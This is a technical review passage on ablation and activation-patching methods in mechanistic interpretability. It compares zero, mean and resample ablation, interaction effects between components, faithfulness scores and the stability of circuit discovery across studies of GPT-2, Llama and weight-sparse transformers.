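PIE is the change in $\Psi$ along $\delta_a$ when the bypass is corrupted, and NIE is the change along $\delta_a$ when the bypass is clean. They differ only if the slope of $\Psi$ in the direction $\delta_a$ changes as the stream moves along $\delta_B$. A second derivative measures how fast a slope changes, so adding up these changes over the parallelogram $P$ gives, for each pair of prompts,

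$$\mathrm{INT} = \delta_a^\top \bar{H}\, \delta_B, \qquad |\mathrm{INT}| \le \lVert\delta_a\rVert\,\lVert\delta_B\rVert\,\max_{z \in P}\lVert\nabla^2\Psi(z)\rVert$$

where $\nabla^2\Psi$ is the matrix of second derivatives and $\bar{H}$ is its average over $P$. For the product $a \times b$, both moves have length 1 and the largest second derivative is 1, so the interaction of 1 is as large as the bound allows.

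The bound shrinks as the original and patched activations get closer, but it doesn't imply that a large distance must produce a large interaction. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues gradually moved the activations of six heads in the IOI circuit towards their corrupted values, the interaction grew in magnitude roughly in proportion to the distance. It became more negative for a name mover head and more positive for an S-inhibition head.

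If $\Psi$ is affine (linear plus a constant) over the whole parallelogram, its second derivatives are zero and so is the interaction. Vaidyanathan and colleagues report very small interactions in transformers compiled from programs, and warn that benchmarks built from such models may hide the problem. They attribute the small interactions to the models being piecewise affine, but this explanation is incomplete because a piecewise affine function can still have interactions when the four runs fall on different pieces. For example, $\max(a, b)$ is piecewise affine, and its interaction in the table above is −1.

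They also ranked the attention heads of small language models by NIE and by PIE. The rank correlation between the two was 0.989 for subject-verb agreement, where the corrupted prompt changes a single word from singular to plural. For IOI it was 0.919 when the corrupted prompt swapped the two names, but only 0.509 when it used three different names. This fits the bound, since more similar prompts produce more similar activations. Distance may not be the only reason, though, because the three-name prompt also removes the repeated name that much of the circuit depends on.

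### Interactions in the IOI circuit

Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured both effects for all 144 heads of GPT-2 small on 1,000 pairs of IOI prompts. The table gives averages for six heads, in logit difference, with each head's rank in brackets. Head 9.9 is head 9 of layer 9, counting from zero.

| Head | Role | Restoring (PIE) | Corrupting (NIE) | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name mover | 2.575 (1st) | 0.294 (12th) | −2.281 |
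| 10.10 | Backup name mover | 0.481 (4th) | 0.113 (20th) | −0.368 |
| 8.6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 (133rd) | 1.214 (1st) | 1.236 |
| 5.5 | Induction | 0.020 (19th) | 1.082 (2nd) | 1.062 |
| 3.0 | Duplicate token | 0.000 (63rd) | 0.544 (5th) | 0.544 |
| 10.7 | Negative name mover | −1.614 (144th) | −1.249 (144th) | 0.365 |

Head 9.9 writes the correct name to the output. In the corrupted run no other head is writing that name, so restoring head 9.9 raises the logit difference by 2.575. In the clean run other heads can supply the name, and corrupting head 9.9 lowers the logit difference by only 0.294. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) likewise found in *The Hydra Effect* that later attention layers in a 7-billion-parameter model may partly compensate for an ablated one. This compensation happens downstream of the ablated component, so it is part of the ablation's effect and not a change in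 background conditions.

The duplicate token, induction and S-inhibition heads show the opposite pattern. They help the name mover heads avoid "John", but the corrupted prompt contains neither John nor Mary. Restoring this signal in the corrupted run therefore barely affects the choice between the two names, whereas corrupting it in the clean run makes the model much worse at choosing correctly. The negative name mover, head 10.7, pushes against the right answer in both runs, but less strongly in the clean one.

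These are averages over prompts, and the state of the rest of the network also varies from prompt to prompt. For 22 of the 26 heads in the circuit, the standard deviation of PIE across prompt pairs is larger than the magnitude of its mean.

### Interactions between ablated components

Ablating several components at once adds interactions among them. Let $Y(S)$ now be the output of the clean run with every component in the set $S$ ablated. For two components A and B, the cross-interaction is

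$$\mathrm{xINT}(A,B) = Y(\{A\}) + Y(\{B\}) - Y(\{A,B\}) - Y(\varnothing)$$

This is the amount by which the damage from ablating both exceeds the sum of the separate damages. For larger sets, Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that

$$Y(\varnothing) - Y(S) = \sum_{A \in S} \mathrm{NIE}(A) + \sum_{T \subseteq S,\ |T| \ge 2} \mathrm{xINT}(T)$$

The second sum has one term for every group of two or more members of $S$. Ablating all 118 heads outside the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small gives about $3 \times 10^{35}$ terms. One can measure their total with a single run but can't predict it from single-head scores.

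One experiment used prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", which the model should complete with a number above 32. Mean-ablating the early MLP block MLP1 lowered the model's preference for correct years, measured as a difference in average logits, by 0.374, and ablating MLP2 lowered it by 0.517. Ablating both lowered it by 1.107, which is 0.216 more than the sum of the separate effects. Each block partly compensates for the loss of the other, so testing them separately understates their importance.

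MLP0 and MLP2 had a cross-interaction of −0.391, so ablating both did less damage than expected from ablating each one separately. This is consistent with MLP2 relying on MLP0's output, because ablating MLP0 would then already disrupt part of what MLP2 does.

### Why the obvious remedies fail

One remedy would be to rank components by PIE, which leaves out the interaction. This promotes the name mover heads and most of their backups, but ranks the duplicate token and previous token heads below dozens of others. The circuit needs those heads to identify which name to avoid.

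Using more similar prompts doesn't solve this. When the corrupted prompt only swaps the two names, the interactions nearly vanish and the two rankings are almost the same. But Vaidyanathan and colleagues point out that both rankings would then miss the duplicate token, previous token and induction heads, because both prompts repeat a name.

Keeping the interaction gives only limited evidence of each head's role. A negative value for a head suggests redundancy, but it doesn't show which head would take over from which. For example, backup head 10.10 has an interaction of −0.368, but its cross-interaction with the three name mover heads as a group is −0.015, too small to distinguish from zero.

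Head 11.2, also classed as a backup, has a cross-interaction of 0.008 with head 9.9 alone but 0.596 with the whole group of name movers. Ablating head 11.2 in the intact model raises the logit difference by 0.359. Ablating it after the name movers have been ablated lowers the logit difference by 0.237, since $-0.359 + 0.596 = 0.237$. Whether this head helps or hurts therefore depends on whether the name movers are intact, which no experiment that ablated heads one or two at a time would have shown.

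Testing every combination would find all such cases, but this is impossible for a network of substantial size. Vaidyanathan and colleagues still recommend measuring interactions because they can reveal that a component's score depends on the prompt or on other components. A large interaction is a good reason to distrust a single score, but a small one is weak evidence that the score is safe to use, as head 11.2 shows.

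### Consequences for zero, mean and resample ablation

PIE and INT are defined using a second prompt, which resample ablation and paired patching provide. The values used in zero and mean ablation don't come from a run on any single prompt, so there is no corrupted run in which to restore the component. The argument about distance and curvature still applies, because it needs only four points that form a parallelogram. One can choose two backgrounds, give the component its original activation in both, and then overwrite it with the same constant in both. The same bound holds for the difference between the two effects, with $\delta_a$ equal to the distance from the original activation to the constant.

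The bound is therefore tightest, on average, for mean ablation, which moves activations least. The root-mean-square distance for independent resampling is $\sqrt{2}$ times as large. For zero ablation, the distance depends on the constant part of the activation, $m$. If $\lVert m \rVert^2 = 8V$, zero ablation moves the activation three times as far as mean ablation, so its effect can vary more with the background. When two such components are zero-ablated together, the bound scales with both distances and is nine times as large as for mean ablation.

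According to *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, the largest activation in LLaMA2-7B's residual stream averages about 2,557, with a standard deviation of 141. Zeroing this activation therefore changes it about 18 times as much as replacing it with its mean typically does.

The size of an interaction also depends on the curvature along the way, so a looser bound doesn't guarantee a larger interaction. In the experiment on years, the cross-interaction between MLP1 and MLP2 was 0.216 with mean ablation and 0.194 with paired patching. Between MLP0 and MLP2, it was −0.391 and −0.429, respectively. This agreement is unsurprising because both methods used replacements from prompts whose starting year ended in 01. The experiment did not include zero ablation, for which the bound allows the largest difference.

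### Testing a circuit against an ablated background

In a faithfulness test, researchers overwrite the activations of every component outside the circuit, which may be most of the network. The circuit's components then run alongside a set of activations that no input produces. A component's effect in either the intact or the overwritten network may be a poor guide to its effect in the other.

The background can change a lot even if each component's output changes only a little. Suppose ablating each of the 118 heads outside the IOI circuit shifts the residual stream by a distance $r$. Ablating them all shifts it by about $\sqrt{118}\,r \approx 11r$ if the directions are unrelated, and by $118r$ if they are the same. Zero ablation could come close to $118r$ if the constant parts of the heads' outputs point in similar directions, because it removes those parts, whereas mean ablation leaves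 them in place.

The product example shows what this can do to a score. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) measures faithfulness relative to a network in which everything is ablated:

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,[\,m(C) - m(\varnothing)\,]}{\mathbb{E}\,[\,m(M) - m(\varnothing)\,]}$$

Faithfulness is $\frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$, where $m$ is the performance measure, $C$ the circuit with its complement ablated, $M$ the full model and $\varnothing$ the fully ablated network. Suppose the performance measure is $a \times b$ and the circuit contains only $a$. Suppose also that $b$ is always 1, and that $a$ is 1 on the test prompts but averages ½ over the reference distribution. With mean ablation, the full model and the circuit both score 1 and the fully ablated network scores ½, so faithfulness is 1. With zero ablation, the circuit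 scores $1 \times 0 = 0$, the same as the fully ablated network, so faithfulness is 0.

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, rely heavily on complement ablation. They trained small transformers on Python code while forcing most weights to zero, then searched for the smallest circuit that could still do a given task with every other node fixed at its mean. One circuit, which chooses the right quotation mark to close a string, has only 12 nodes and 9 edges. They argue that an unnatural background matters only if the circuit depends on the ablated nodes, and that in that case the background would usually make performance worse.

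This is a reasonable defence of a circuit that passes the test, since a circuit is unlikely to work well by accident in conditions that never occurred in training. The defence is weaker when a search selected the circuit for performing well against that same background. The defence also implies that a failed test is hard to interpret, because the circuit may be missing part of the mechanism, or it may contain the whole mechanism but lack a condition the mechanism needs.

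Another experiment by Gao and colleagues avoids the problem by testing the intact model. Their circuit for closing nested lists averages a signal from opening brackets over the whole context. They predicted that longer lists would dilute this average and cause mistakes, and the unablated model did make those mistakes. This is good evidence for the circuit because the prediction held with the rest of the network in its normal state.

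Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, propose testing a circuit against many backgrounds at once. Let $\mathcal{H}(Z)$ be the set of all states that the complement reaches as the input varies over a region $Z$. A circuit is patching-robust if, for every reference input $x_j$,

$$\lVert f_C(x_j \mid \alpha) - f(x_j) \rVert \le \delta \qquad \text{for all } \alpha \in \mathcal{H}(Z)$$

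where $f$ is the full network, $f_C(x_j \mid \alpha)$ is the circuit's output with the complement fixed in state $\alpha$, and $\delta$ is the permitted error. Software for verifying neural networks can prove that the condition holds throughout the region, which sampling can't do. Hadad and colleagues demonstrated this on image models.

Their definition rules out circuits that work only when the complement happens to be in one particular state. But like resample ablation, it allows the circuit and the complement to reflect different inputs. Zero and mean ablation usually put the complement in a state outside $\mathcal{H}(Z)$, where the definition doesn't guarantee that the circuit works.

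### Constant signals as background conditions

Some background conditions are the same on every prompt. For example, GPT-2 has a vector for each position, which it adds to the token's vector at the start. A previous token head needs this position information to find the token just before the current one. Zeroing a component that passes the information along can therefore stop the head from working, even though the component carries nothing specific to the prompt. The edge that Miller and colleagues examined in a compiled transformer is a similar case.

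Mean and resample ablation preserve position information only if the replacement comes from the same position. A mean over all positions would give every position the same vector, so the previous token head could fail much as it does under zero ablation.

The very large activations in language models are another constant signal. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* found that they mostly occur at the first token and at tokens such as full stops, and that later attention heads concentrate on those tokens. The values the heads take from those tokens are nearly the same for every prompt, so they act as a constant added to the heads' output. Zeroing these activations changes the conditions under which many later heads operate.

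This matters much more in some models than in others. In *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment on a wide range of models. For LLaMA-3.2-3B, zeroing the massive activations raised perplexity on a collection of Wikipedia articles from 7.26 to about 18,441, while replacing them with their means left it at 7.26. For Falcon-7B, zeroing raised perplexity from 10.89 to 109.65. For OPT-6.7B, perplexity stayed at 10.99 with either replacement.

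Owen and colleagues found no clear way to tell in advance which models would be affected. A researcher who zero-ablates everything outside a circuit, including such activations, should therefore repeat the test with those activations set to their means. If the circuit fails with zeros but works with means, it depends on a constant signal from outside, and the failure is not evidence that the circuit lacks a component that processes the prompt.

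## How the replacement value changes faithfulness scores and circuit membership

A faithfulness score depends on the test as well as the circuit. Miller and colleagues raised this issue in 2024 by testing three circuits that other researchers had published. They ablated the rest of the model in several reasonable-looking ways and found that the same circuit could score much better or much worse depending on the method. Later work also offers more mixed evidence on whether the replacement value changes which components a search selects.

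### Six choices behind one score

Miller and colleagues describe an ablation experiment by six choices. The researcher chooses how finely to divide the network, for example into heads and MLP blocks or into single neurons, and whether to overwrite nodes, edges or branches, where a branch is one complete path from input to output. The researcher also chooses the replacement value, the token positions, whether to corrupt a clean run or restore a corrupted one, and whether to overwrite the circuit or its complement. The measure of performance is a further choice.

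Branches allow the strictest tests, but their number grows exponentially with the number of layers, so Miller and colleagues left them out of their experiments. The team also reviewed seven earlier studies and found that no two made the same six choices. A higher score in one paper than in another may therefore be due more to differences in the tests than to differences in the circuits.

### The IOI circuit under other tests

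The IOI circuit recovered 87% of the logit difference in a test that ablated heads outside the circuit, position by position, with means from prompts that contain three different names. Miller and colleagues changed parts of this test and measured the effect on the logit difference recovered.

| Change to the test | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Resampled activations instead of means | Lower |
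| More prompts in each mean | Higher |
| Edges instead of nodes | Much higher |
| All token positions instead of those the circuit specifies | Lower |
| Only prompts that name the recipient second ("John and Mary ... John") or first ("Mary and John ... John") | Higher for one order than for the other |
| Averaging each prompt's percentage instead of dividing one average by the other | Much higher |

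Only the first two rows concern the replacement value. They agree, since resampling is the same as taking a mean over a single prompt. Miller and colleagues found a statistically significant difference between resampling and a mean over 100 prompts when they ablated nodes (p = 0.00001), but not when they ablated edges.

The lower score under resampling suggests that later components respond nonlinearly, provided that the means and the resampled activations come from comparable prompts. If the response were linear, mean ablation and resampling would give the same average logit difference, because resampled activations average out to the mean and a linear function preserves averages. Resampling would only add scatter. One plausible reason for the lower score is that a single corrupted prompt supplies particular names, which the remaining heads may act on, while an average over many prompts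 favours no particular name.

Switching from node to edge ablation had a larger effect. The node ablation that Wang and colleagues used keeps every connection between circuit heads active, including those the circuit omits. Ablating edges at the specified token positions comes closest to testing their hypothesis, and it gave a median score well over 100%. The isolated circuit gave the right name a larger advantage than the intact model did, so the omitted connections must, on balance, have been reducing that advantage. Miller and colleagues suggest that a score above 100% or below 0% would have made Wang and colleagues much less confident and might have led them to include different edges.

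#### Averages and individual prompts

The last row of the table involves no change to the model's activations at all. The two ways of computing the score are

$$100 \times \frac{\mathbb{E}[\Delta F(x)]}{\mathbb{E}[\Delta M(x)]} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \mathbb{E}\left[100 \times \frac{\Delta F(x)}{\Delta M(x)}\right]$$

Suppose the full model, $M$, has logit differences of 4 and 0.1 on two prompts, and the ablated model, $F$, has 3 and 1. The first formula divides the average for $F$, 2, by the average for $M$, 2.05, which gives 98%. The second averages the ratios for each prompt, 75% and 1,000%, which gives about 538%. A prompt on which the full model's logit difference is close to zero can dominate the second score.

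Some individual prompts in the IOI data scored tens of thousands of percent, probably because of a tiny denominator more than any property of the circuit. But scores for the middle half of the prompts also spanned up to 50 percentage points, which a few tiny denominators can't explain. On many prompts the circuit's preference for the right name is much stronger or weaker than the full model's, even though the averages nearly match. Miller and colleagues point out that a circuit's average could be good only because scores that are far too high offset scores that are far too low, and they recommend reporting the worst cases as well.

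### Two more circuits

The second circuit completes Python docstrings, the descriptions programmers write inside functions, by predicting the name of the function's next argument. It comes from a small model with four attention layers and no MLP blocks. The original researchers ablated whole nodes by resampling their activations at all token positions, and counted how often the right name ranked first. When Miller and colleagues ablated edges instead, the circuit scored much better with means than with resampled activations. They conclude that if the original researchers had ablated edges, they might have trusted their circuit more using means and much less using resampling.

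The circuit's description specifies the token positions at which each component works, but the original test did not use this information. Scores fell sharply when Miller and colleagues restricted the circuit to those positions, which suggests that its components are also important at other positions in the prompt.

The third circuit, in Pythia-2.8B, recalls which sport a famous athlete plays. The prompt gives Tiger Woods and golf as an example, then names a second athlete, such as Phil Simms, and the model must answer football, basketball or baseball. The corrupted prompt replaces the second athlete with one who plays a different sport, such as Babe Ruth.

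When Miller and colleagues replaced all of the model's activations with mean activations, it answered correctly about a third of the time, the same as guessing among three sports. When they used activations from the corrupted prompts instead, its accuracy was 0%. Accuracy was also 0% when they kept the circuit intact and replaced everything else with activations from the corrupted prompts.

The score is exactly 0% because every corrupted prompt names an athlete from another sport, so the replacement values always favor a wrong answer. If the researchers had chosen the second athlete at random, and the three sports were equally common, a third of the replacements would have favored the right sport. The fully overwritten model would then have scored about 33%, as it did with mean ablation. The 0% score therefore shows that the circuit's signal was too weak to outweigh the evidence for a wrong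 answer from the rest of the model, not that the circuit is worse than guessing.

The result also does not refute the original finding, which concerned where the model retrieves the fact about each athlete. The paper did not claim to have found every component needed to state that fact.

### An edge that belongs under one method only

Nobody can check a circuit found in a trained model against the true answer, so Miller and colleagues used transformers compiled with Tracr, a tool that converts a short program into a network's weights. In the transformer that tracks the proportion of x's, the edge that supplies only positions belongs to the circuit under zero ablation but not under resample ablation.

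This difference had distorted an earlier benchmark. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* tested three search algorithms on this model and on a second compiled model, which reverses a sequence. ACDC, which the paper introduced, works backwards from the output, ablating one edge at a time and discarding those that make little difference. Subnetwork probing learns which parts it can ablate while keeping the output close to the original. Head importance scoring estimates the effect of each ablation from gradients, which measure how much small changes affect the output. None of the three fully recovered the supposedly correct circuits.

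All three algorithms used resampling or an approximation to it, but they were scored against the edges that the model needs under zero ablation. An algorithm that correctly found the position edge to be irrelevant under resampling therefore scored lower. When Miller and colleagues instead scored the algorithms against the edges needed under resampling, all three scored perfectly on both models, ranking every correct edge above every incorrect one.

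Miller and colleagues also adapted subnetwork probing and head importance scoring at the same time, so that both evaluated edges directly. These algorithms had originally evaluated nodes, and the benchmark had then included every edge between two important nodes, even if the edge itself did nothing. The improvement in these two algorithms therefore has two causes. ACDC already evaluated edges, so its result is clearer evidence that a mismatch in replacement values can make a correct search look faulty.

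A compiled model is an extreme case because the position signal is exactly constant and the program is known. But the same problem can arise when researchers evaluate a new algorithm by its overlap with a published circuit. If the published circuit came from mean ablation and the algorithm uses zero ablation, both may be correct about some of the components they disagree on, each for its own ablation method.

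### Membership in trained models

In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) examined how much a circuit changes with the method used to find it. They varied several search settings together on GPT-2 small and obtained 125 circuits, many of them very different from one another. They conclude that the structure a search finds depends on its method and is not a single circuit that the model contains.

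They measured the similarity of two circuits with the Jaccard index, which is the number of edges in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. The index is 1 for identical circuits and 0 for circuits that share no edges. Most of their circuit searches used EAP-IG (edge attribution patching with integrated gradients), which estimates the effect of patching each edge from gradients taken at several points between the clean and the corrupted prompt.

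Some of their most striking comparisons change more than the replacement value. For Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on the task of completing a range of years, they report that the index fell to 0.086 when they switched from means to paired patching and also took the median of each edge's scores over the prompts instead of the sum. In their detailed results, changing only the replacement value gave an index of 0.571. The much larger drop came when they also changed how they combined the scores.

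The table below uses the same results to compare the effect of changing the replacement value with ordinary sampling noise. The first two columns of numbers compare circuits found with different replacement values and otherwise identical settings. An overall mean uses one average for all token positions, while a positional mean uses a separate average for each. The last column gives the average index between circuits that Méloux and colleagues found with one fixed method after randomly redrawing the prompts from the same dataset 100 times. A dash marks a comparison that cannot be calculated from the published figures.

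| Model and task | Patching and overall mean | Patching and positional mean | Redrawn prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, IOI | 1.000 | 0.783 | 0.67 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, IOI | 0.714 | 0.500 | 0.39 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, verb agreement | 1.000 | 0.962 | 0.66 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, verb agreement | 0.960 | 0.808 | 0.69 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, years | 0.571 | – | 0.33 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, IOI | – | 0.182 | 0.34 |

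In every row except the last, changing the replacement value altered the circuit less than drawing new prompts did. For IOI in GPT-2 small, patching and ablating with the overall mean gave the same 20 edges.

Where patching and the overall mean selected different circuits, the larger circuit contained every edge of the smaller one, as the circuit sizes and the index together show. For the years task, all 16 edges found with patching were among the 28 found with means. For IOI in Llama-3.2-1B, all five edges found with means were among the seven found with patching. The verb agreement circuits in the Instruct model had 24 and 25 edges, with 24 in common.

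The exception in the last row is hard to interpret because neither circuit reproduces the model well. With everything else ablated, their answers differed from the full model's on 69% and 82% of prompts. The circuits have seven and six edges and share only two, but two poor circuits can easily differ, so this small overlap is weak evidence about the effect of the replacement value.

The choice between the two kinds of mean can matter more than the choice between a mean and patching. For the years task in the Instruct model, the overall mean gave a circuit of 28 edges and the positional mean gave one of 33. They shared only 14 edges, a Jaccard index of 0.298. A paper that reports "mean ablation" therefore omits an important detail if it doesn't specify which positions the average includes.

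Changing the gradient estimate had larger effects. For IOI in GPT-2 small, three alternative estimates, all with patching, gave indices of 0.696, 0.391 and 0.042 against the 20-edge circuit. The last selected five edges, only one of which was among the 20. Méloux and colleagues also calculated each edge's effect exactly for this task, and found that it typically varied across prompts by about half its average size. Under the simplest gradient estimate, the variation often exceeded the average. Much of the instability in these circuits therefore comes from the prompts and the approximation.

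These results give almost no evidence about zero ablation. Méloux and colleagues report only one search with zeros, for verb agreement in GPT-2 small, where nearly every method found the same single edge. Patching and mean ablation both preserve the constant part of an activation, at least when the mean is computed separately at each token position, so we can't infer from their agreement what happens when zero ablation removes that part.

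In a separate experiment on GPT-2 small, Méloux and colleagues added Gaussian noise to the prompts' token embeddings, with amplitudes from 0.01 to 5. The selected circuits changed with the amplitude and were least stable at around 0.2. A circuit found with weak noise may therefore not reappear with strong noise.

### The dispute over weight-sparse circuits

Gao and colleagues preferred mean ablation in their weight-sparse transformers for practical reasons. They computed the means over the whole pretraining distribution of general Python code, rather than over the prompts for one task, so ablation also removes contributions that are constant within a task but vary across ordinary code.

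One of their tasks shows the difference this makes. A program creates a variable called "current" as either a set or an empty string, and the model must later decide whether to follow the name with ".add" or "+=". To do this, one attention head copies the variable's name to the place where the program created the set or string. A later head uses the name to find that place and retrieve the type.

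The two prompts in a pair use the same variable name and differ only in its type. If a researcher replaces the first head's activation with its activation from the other prompt, the new activation still carries the right name, so the first step still works and the test can't detect the head's role. Replacing the activation with its mean over general code removes the name, and the second step then has no name to search for. Gao and colleagues found in early experiments that paired patching made it much easier for circuits to score well, but that those circuits were unsatisfying as explanations.

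In this trained model, as in the compiled transformer, the test leaves a component out of the circuit because the replacement preserves what the component contributes. The direction of the error depends on the reference distribution. A mean over prompts that all used the name "current" would also have preserved the name, while resampling from general code would have removed it.

Gao and colleagues acknowledge that resampling activations from general code would be a stricter test than their mean ablation. They compare their method with causal scrubbing, in which researchers replace activations with others that the proposed explanation treats as interchangeable. Under that standard, a component outside the circuit should be able to take any value it has on ordinary code without affecting the task. This was much harder for their circuits to satisfy than mean ablation.

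Gao and colleagues argue that unnatural states should usually lower a circuit's score, and they also use this argument to answer the objection that mean ablation affects performance unpredictably. Another objection is that mean ablation can remove variation that the model relies on. To address this, they ablated the circuit itself, and performance collapsed. This shows that the circuit is necessary, but it doesn't rule out that the full model also relies on other components. Their pruning method also adjusts the scale and offset of the final logits after choosing the circuit, which can repair some of the damage from ablation. They say it is unclear whether this is principled.

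A 2026 replication confirmed that weight-sparse models usually yield smaller circuits than ordinary ones, but found that pruning can produce circuits that solve a task differently from the full model. In one task, the model had to choose "him" or "her" to match the first of two names. The two names in the pruning prompts always had opposite genders, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the pronoun that didn't match the second name. Pruning often produced circuits that used only this shortcut, and they failed when both names had the same gender, although the full model still usually answered correctly.

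Pruning even found a circuit for a nonsense task in which the correct next word was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. The circuit needed about 30 nodes, compared with about 10 for the ordinary pronoun task. The larger size is somewhat reassuring, but a method that only revealed existing mechanisms should not have found a small, accurate circuit for the nonsense task.

These failures are stronger evidence against the pruning method than against mean ablation. Most of the replication used zero ablation, because it usually gave much smaller circuits at the same level of performance. In the compiled transformer, by contrast, zero ablation required an additional edge. Layer normalisation probably contributes to the smaller circuits by amplifying the circuit's small remaining output. When the replication held the normalisation scales at their original values, the circuits grew.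 A search that rewards small circuits can therefore favour a replacement value because of artefacts that value creates.

### Where zeros and means agree

Li and Subramani checked whether their conclusions depended on zero ablation by repeating the main experiments with mean ablation. They found the circuits with EAP-IG and with relevance patching (RelP), which passes gradients through the network's nonlinear steps differently. In the table below, necessity is the extra accuracy lost from ablating the circuit rather than a random set, as a fraction of the model's original accuracy. The specificity gap is the extra accuracy lost, in percentage points, from ablating the task's own circuit rather than other tasks' circuits.

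| Circuits | Necessity, zero | Necessity, mean | Specificity gap, zero | Specificity gap, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks, EAP-IG | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| Heads and MLP blocks, RelP | 0.11 | 0.14 | 5.4 | 6.9 |
| Neurons, EAP-IG | 0.49 | 0.49 | 29.4 | 36.1 |
| Neurons, RelP | 0.50 | 0.45 | 26.8 | 30.7 |

Zero and mean ablation lead to the same main conclusion, that circuits made of heads and MLP blocks are hardly specific to their tasks, while circuits made of neurons are much more so. Across 180 combinations of model, task and ablated circuit, the accuracy losses under zero and mean ablation correlated at 0.97 for heads and MLP blocks. For neurons, the correlation was 0.86 with EAP-IG and 0.80 with RelP.

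Scores from zero and mean ablation can be highly correlated and still differ in size. For neuron circuits found with RelP, average necessity in the two Llama models fell from 0.48 and 0.49 with zero ablation to 0.39 and 0.36 with mean ablation, though the circuits still mattered more than random neurons.

This agreement doesn't show that zero and mean ablation would select the same circuits. Li and Subramani first selected the circuits using gradient estimates of paired patching, and changed the replacement value only when they tested them. The circuits also depended strongly on the selection method. For the same task, the EAP-IG and RelP circuits of heads and MLP blocks had a Jaccard index of only 0.23, whereas the EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks averaged 0.56. The experiments also ablated the circuit and left its complement intact. A faithfulness test ablates the complement, which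 is usually much larger, so the choice between zeros and means could change the circuit's background more.

#### The syntactic agreement study

Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025), in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units within large language models*, also compared zeros with a mean. They studied 67 grammatical phenomena in seven models, using pairs of one grammatical and one ungrammatical sentence. For each phenomenon, they selected the 1% of residual stream units whose values differed most reliably between the grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. They then overwrote those units and measured how often the model still gave the grammatical sentence the higher probability.

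The accuracy losses under zero and mean ablation correlated almost perfectly in five models (Llama, Falcon, Phi, DeepSeek and Mistral), but the correlation was 0.766 in Gemma and only 0.541 in GPT-2 XL. Kryvosheieva and colleagues connect this pattern to the size of the mean, which was around 0.0001 or smaller in the first five models.

Their mean, however, was a single number for each phenomenon, averaged over all units in all layers. In the five models, this number was extremely close to zero, so mean ablation was almost the same operation as zero ablation, and the near-perfect correlations were to be expected. These correlations are not evidence that zero ablation agrees with the usual mean ablation, which uses a separate average for each component.

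Zero ablation of the selected units lowered accuracy by 7.61 percentage points on average, compared with 1.68 for a random 1% of units. Mean ablation lowered it by 7.88 and 5.82 points, respectively. The loss from the selected units hardly changed, but the gap between selected and random units fell from 5.93 points to 2.06. The original conclusion still holds in a weaker form, and the correlations alone would not have shown this change.

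The increase for random units probably comes from Gemma and GPT-2 XL, since the two ablations gave nearly identical results in the other five models. If those five contributed nothing, Gemma and GPT-2 XL must have lost about 14 points more on average under mean ablation than under zero ablation. One possible reason is that a constant averaged across units may be a poor replacement for most individual units.

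### When the choice matters

The GPT-2 result is easiest to understand with the squared distances used earlier. For a unit with its own mean $m_u$ and variance $V_u$, the expected squared distance between its original activation and the replacement is

$$\text{zero: } m_u^2 + V_u \qquad \text{shared mean } c\text{: } (m_u - c)^2 + V_u \qquad \text{own mean: } V_u$$

A unit whose activation averages 3 with a variance of 1 has an expected squared distance of 10 under zero ablation, 9.9994 with a shared mean of 0.0001, and 1 with its own mean. A shared mean near zero therefore has the same weakness as zero ablation for any unit with a large average. If the shared mean is 1 instead, the distance falls to 5 for this unit but rises from 1 to 2 for a unit with the same variance and an average of zero. In a model like GPT-2 XL, switching from zeros to the shared mean changes the damage from ablating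 some units much more than others, which helps to explain the lower correlation.

For ordinary mean ablation, a researcher can compute $\lVert m \rVert^2$ and $V$ from recorded activations and compare them before ablating anything. If $\lVert m \rVert^2$ is much smaller than $V$, zero and mean ablation are nearly the same intervention, so their results will almost certainly agree. If it is much larger, the two could give very different results, so agreement is better evidence that the conclusion does not depend on the component's constant output. Li and Subramani used a separate mean for each component and position, so their correlation of 0.97 is more informative than the higher correlations in the syntactic agreement study, to the extent that those means were far from zero.

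Zero and mean ablation can agree even when the mean is large, because the constant part may have little effect on later components, as was apparently the case with the massive activations in OPT-6.7B. A small difference between two constants can still matter if it moves a later component across a threshold.

Mean and resample ablation both preserve the mean, so its size does not help in choosing between them. The two methods give different results when the network responds nonlinearly or when the replacement favours a particular wrong answer, as the corrupted sports prompts did. How visible this is also depends on the performance measure, because accuracy changes only when another answer overtakes the right one, while the logit difference changes whenever the margin between them does.

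Circuit membership also depends on a cut-off. An edge whose effect is close to the cut-off can enter or leave the circuit after a small change in the replacement value, as the nested circuits from Méloux and colleagues suggest. But the position edge in the compiled transformer has a measured effect of exactly zero under resampling, so no positive cut-off would include it.

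## Replacement values designed to remove information and add none

Resampling can favour a wrong answer, and zeroing can remove a constant that later components need. Part of the damage from either method therefore does not come from losing information about the input. Researchers have proposed several replacements meant to avoid, or at least control, this extra damage.

### Deletion and spoofing

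Li and Janson distinguish two ways that overwriting an activation can make a model worse. Deletion removes information about the input that later components needed, while spoofing inserts misleading information. A replacement can spoof by making the model treat the input as if it were a different one. It can also contradict information from intact components, which may push later activations into states that never occurred in training.

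A simple classifier illustrates the difference between removing information and spoofing, which means inserting false information. The classifier has two possible inputs and relies on one component to tell them apart. When intact, it gives the right label a probability of 1. The loss is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the intact model's output, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities match. If ablation removes the component's information and the model then gives each label a probability of ½, the loss is $\log 2$, or about 0.69. If ablation instead replaces the component's activation with the one from the other input, the model gives the right label a probability of 0 and the loss is infinite. The component loses the same information in both cases, so the difference in loss is due to spoofing.

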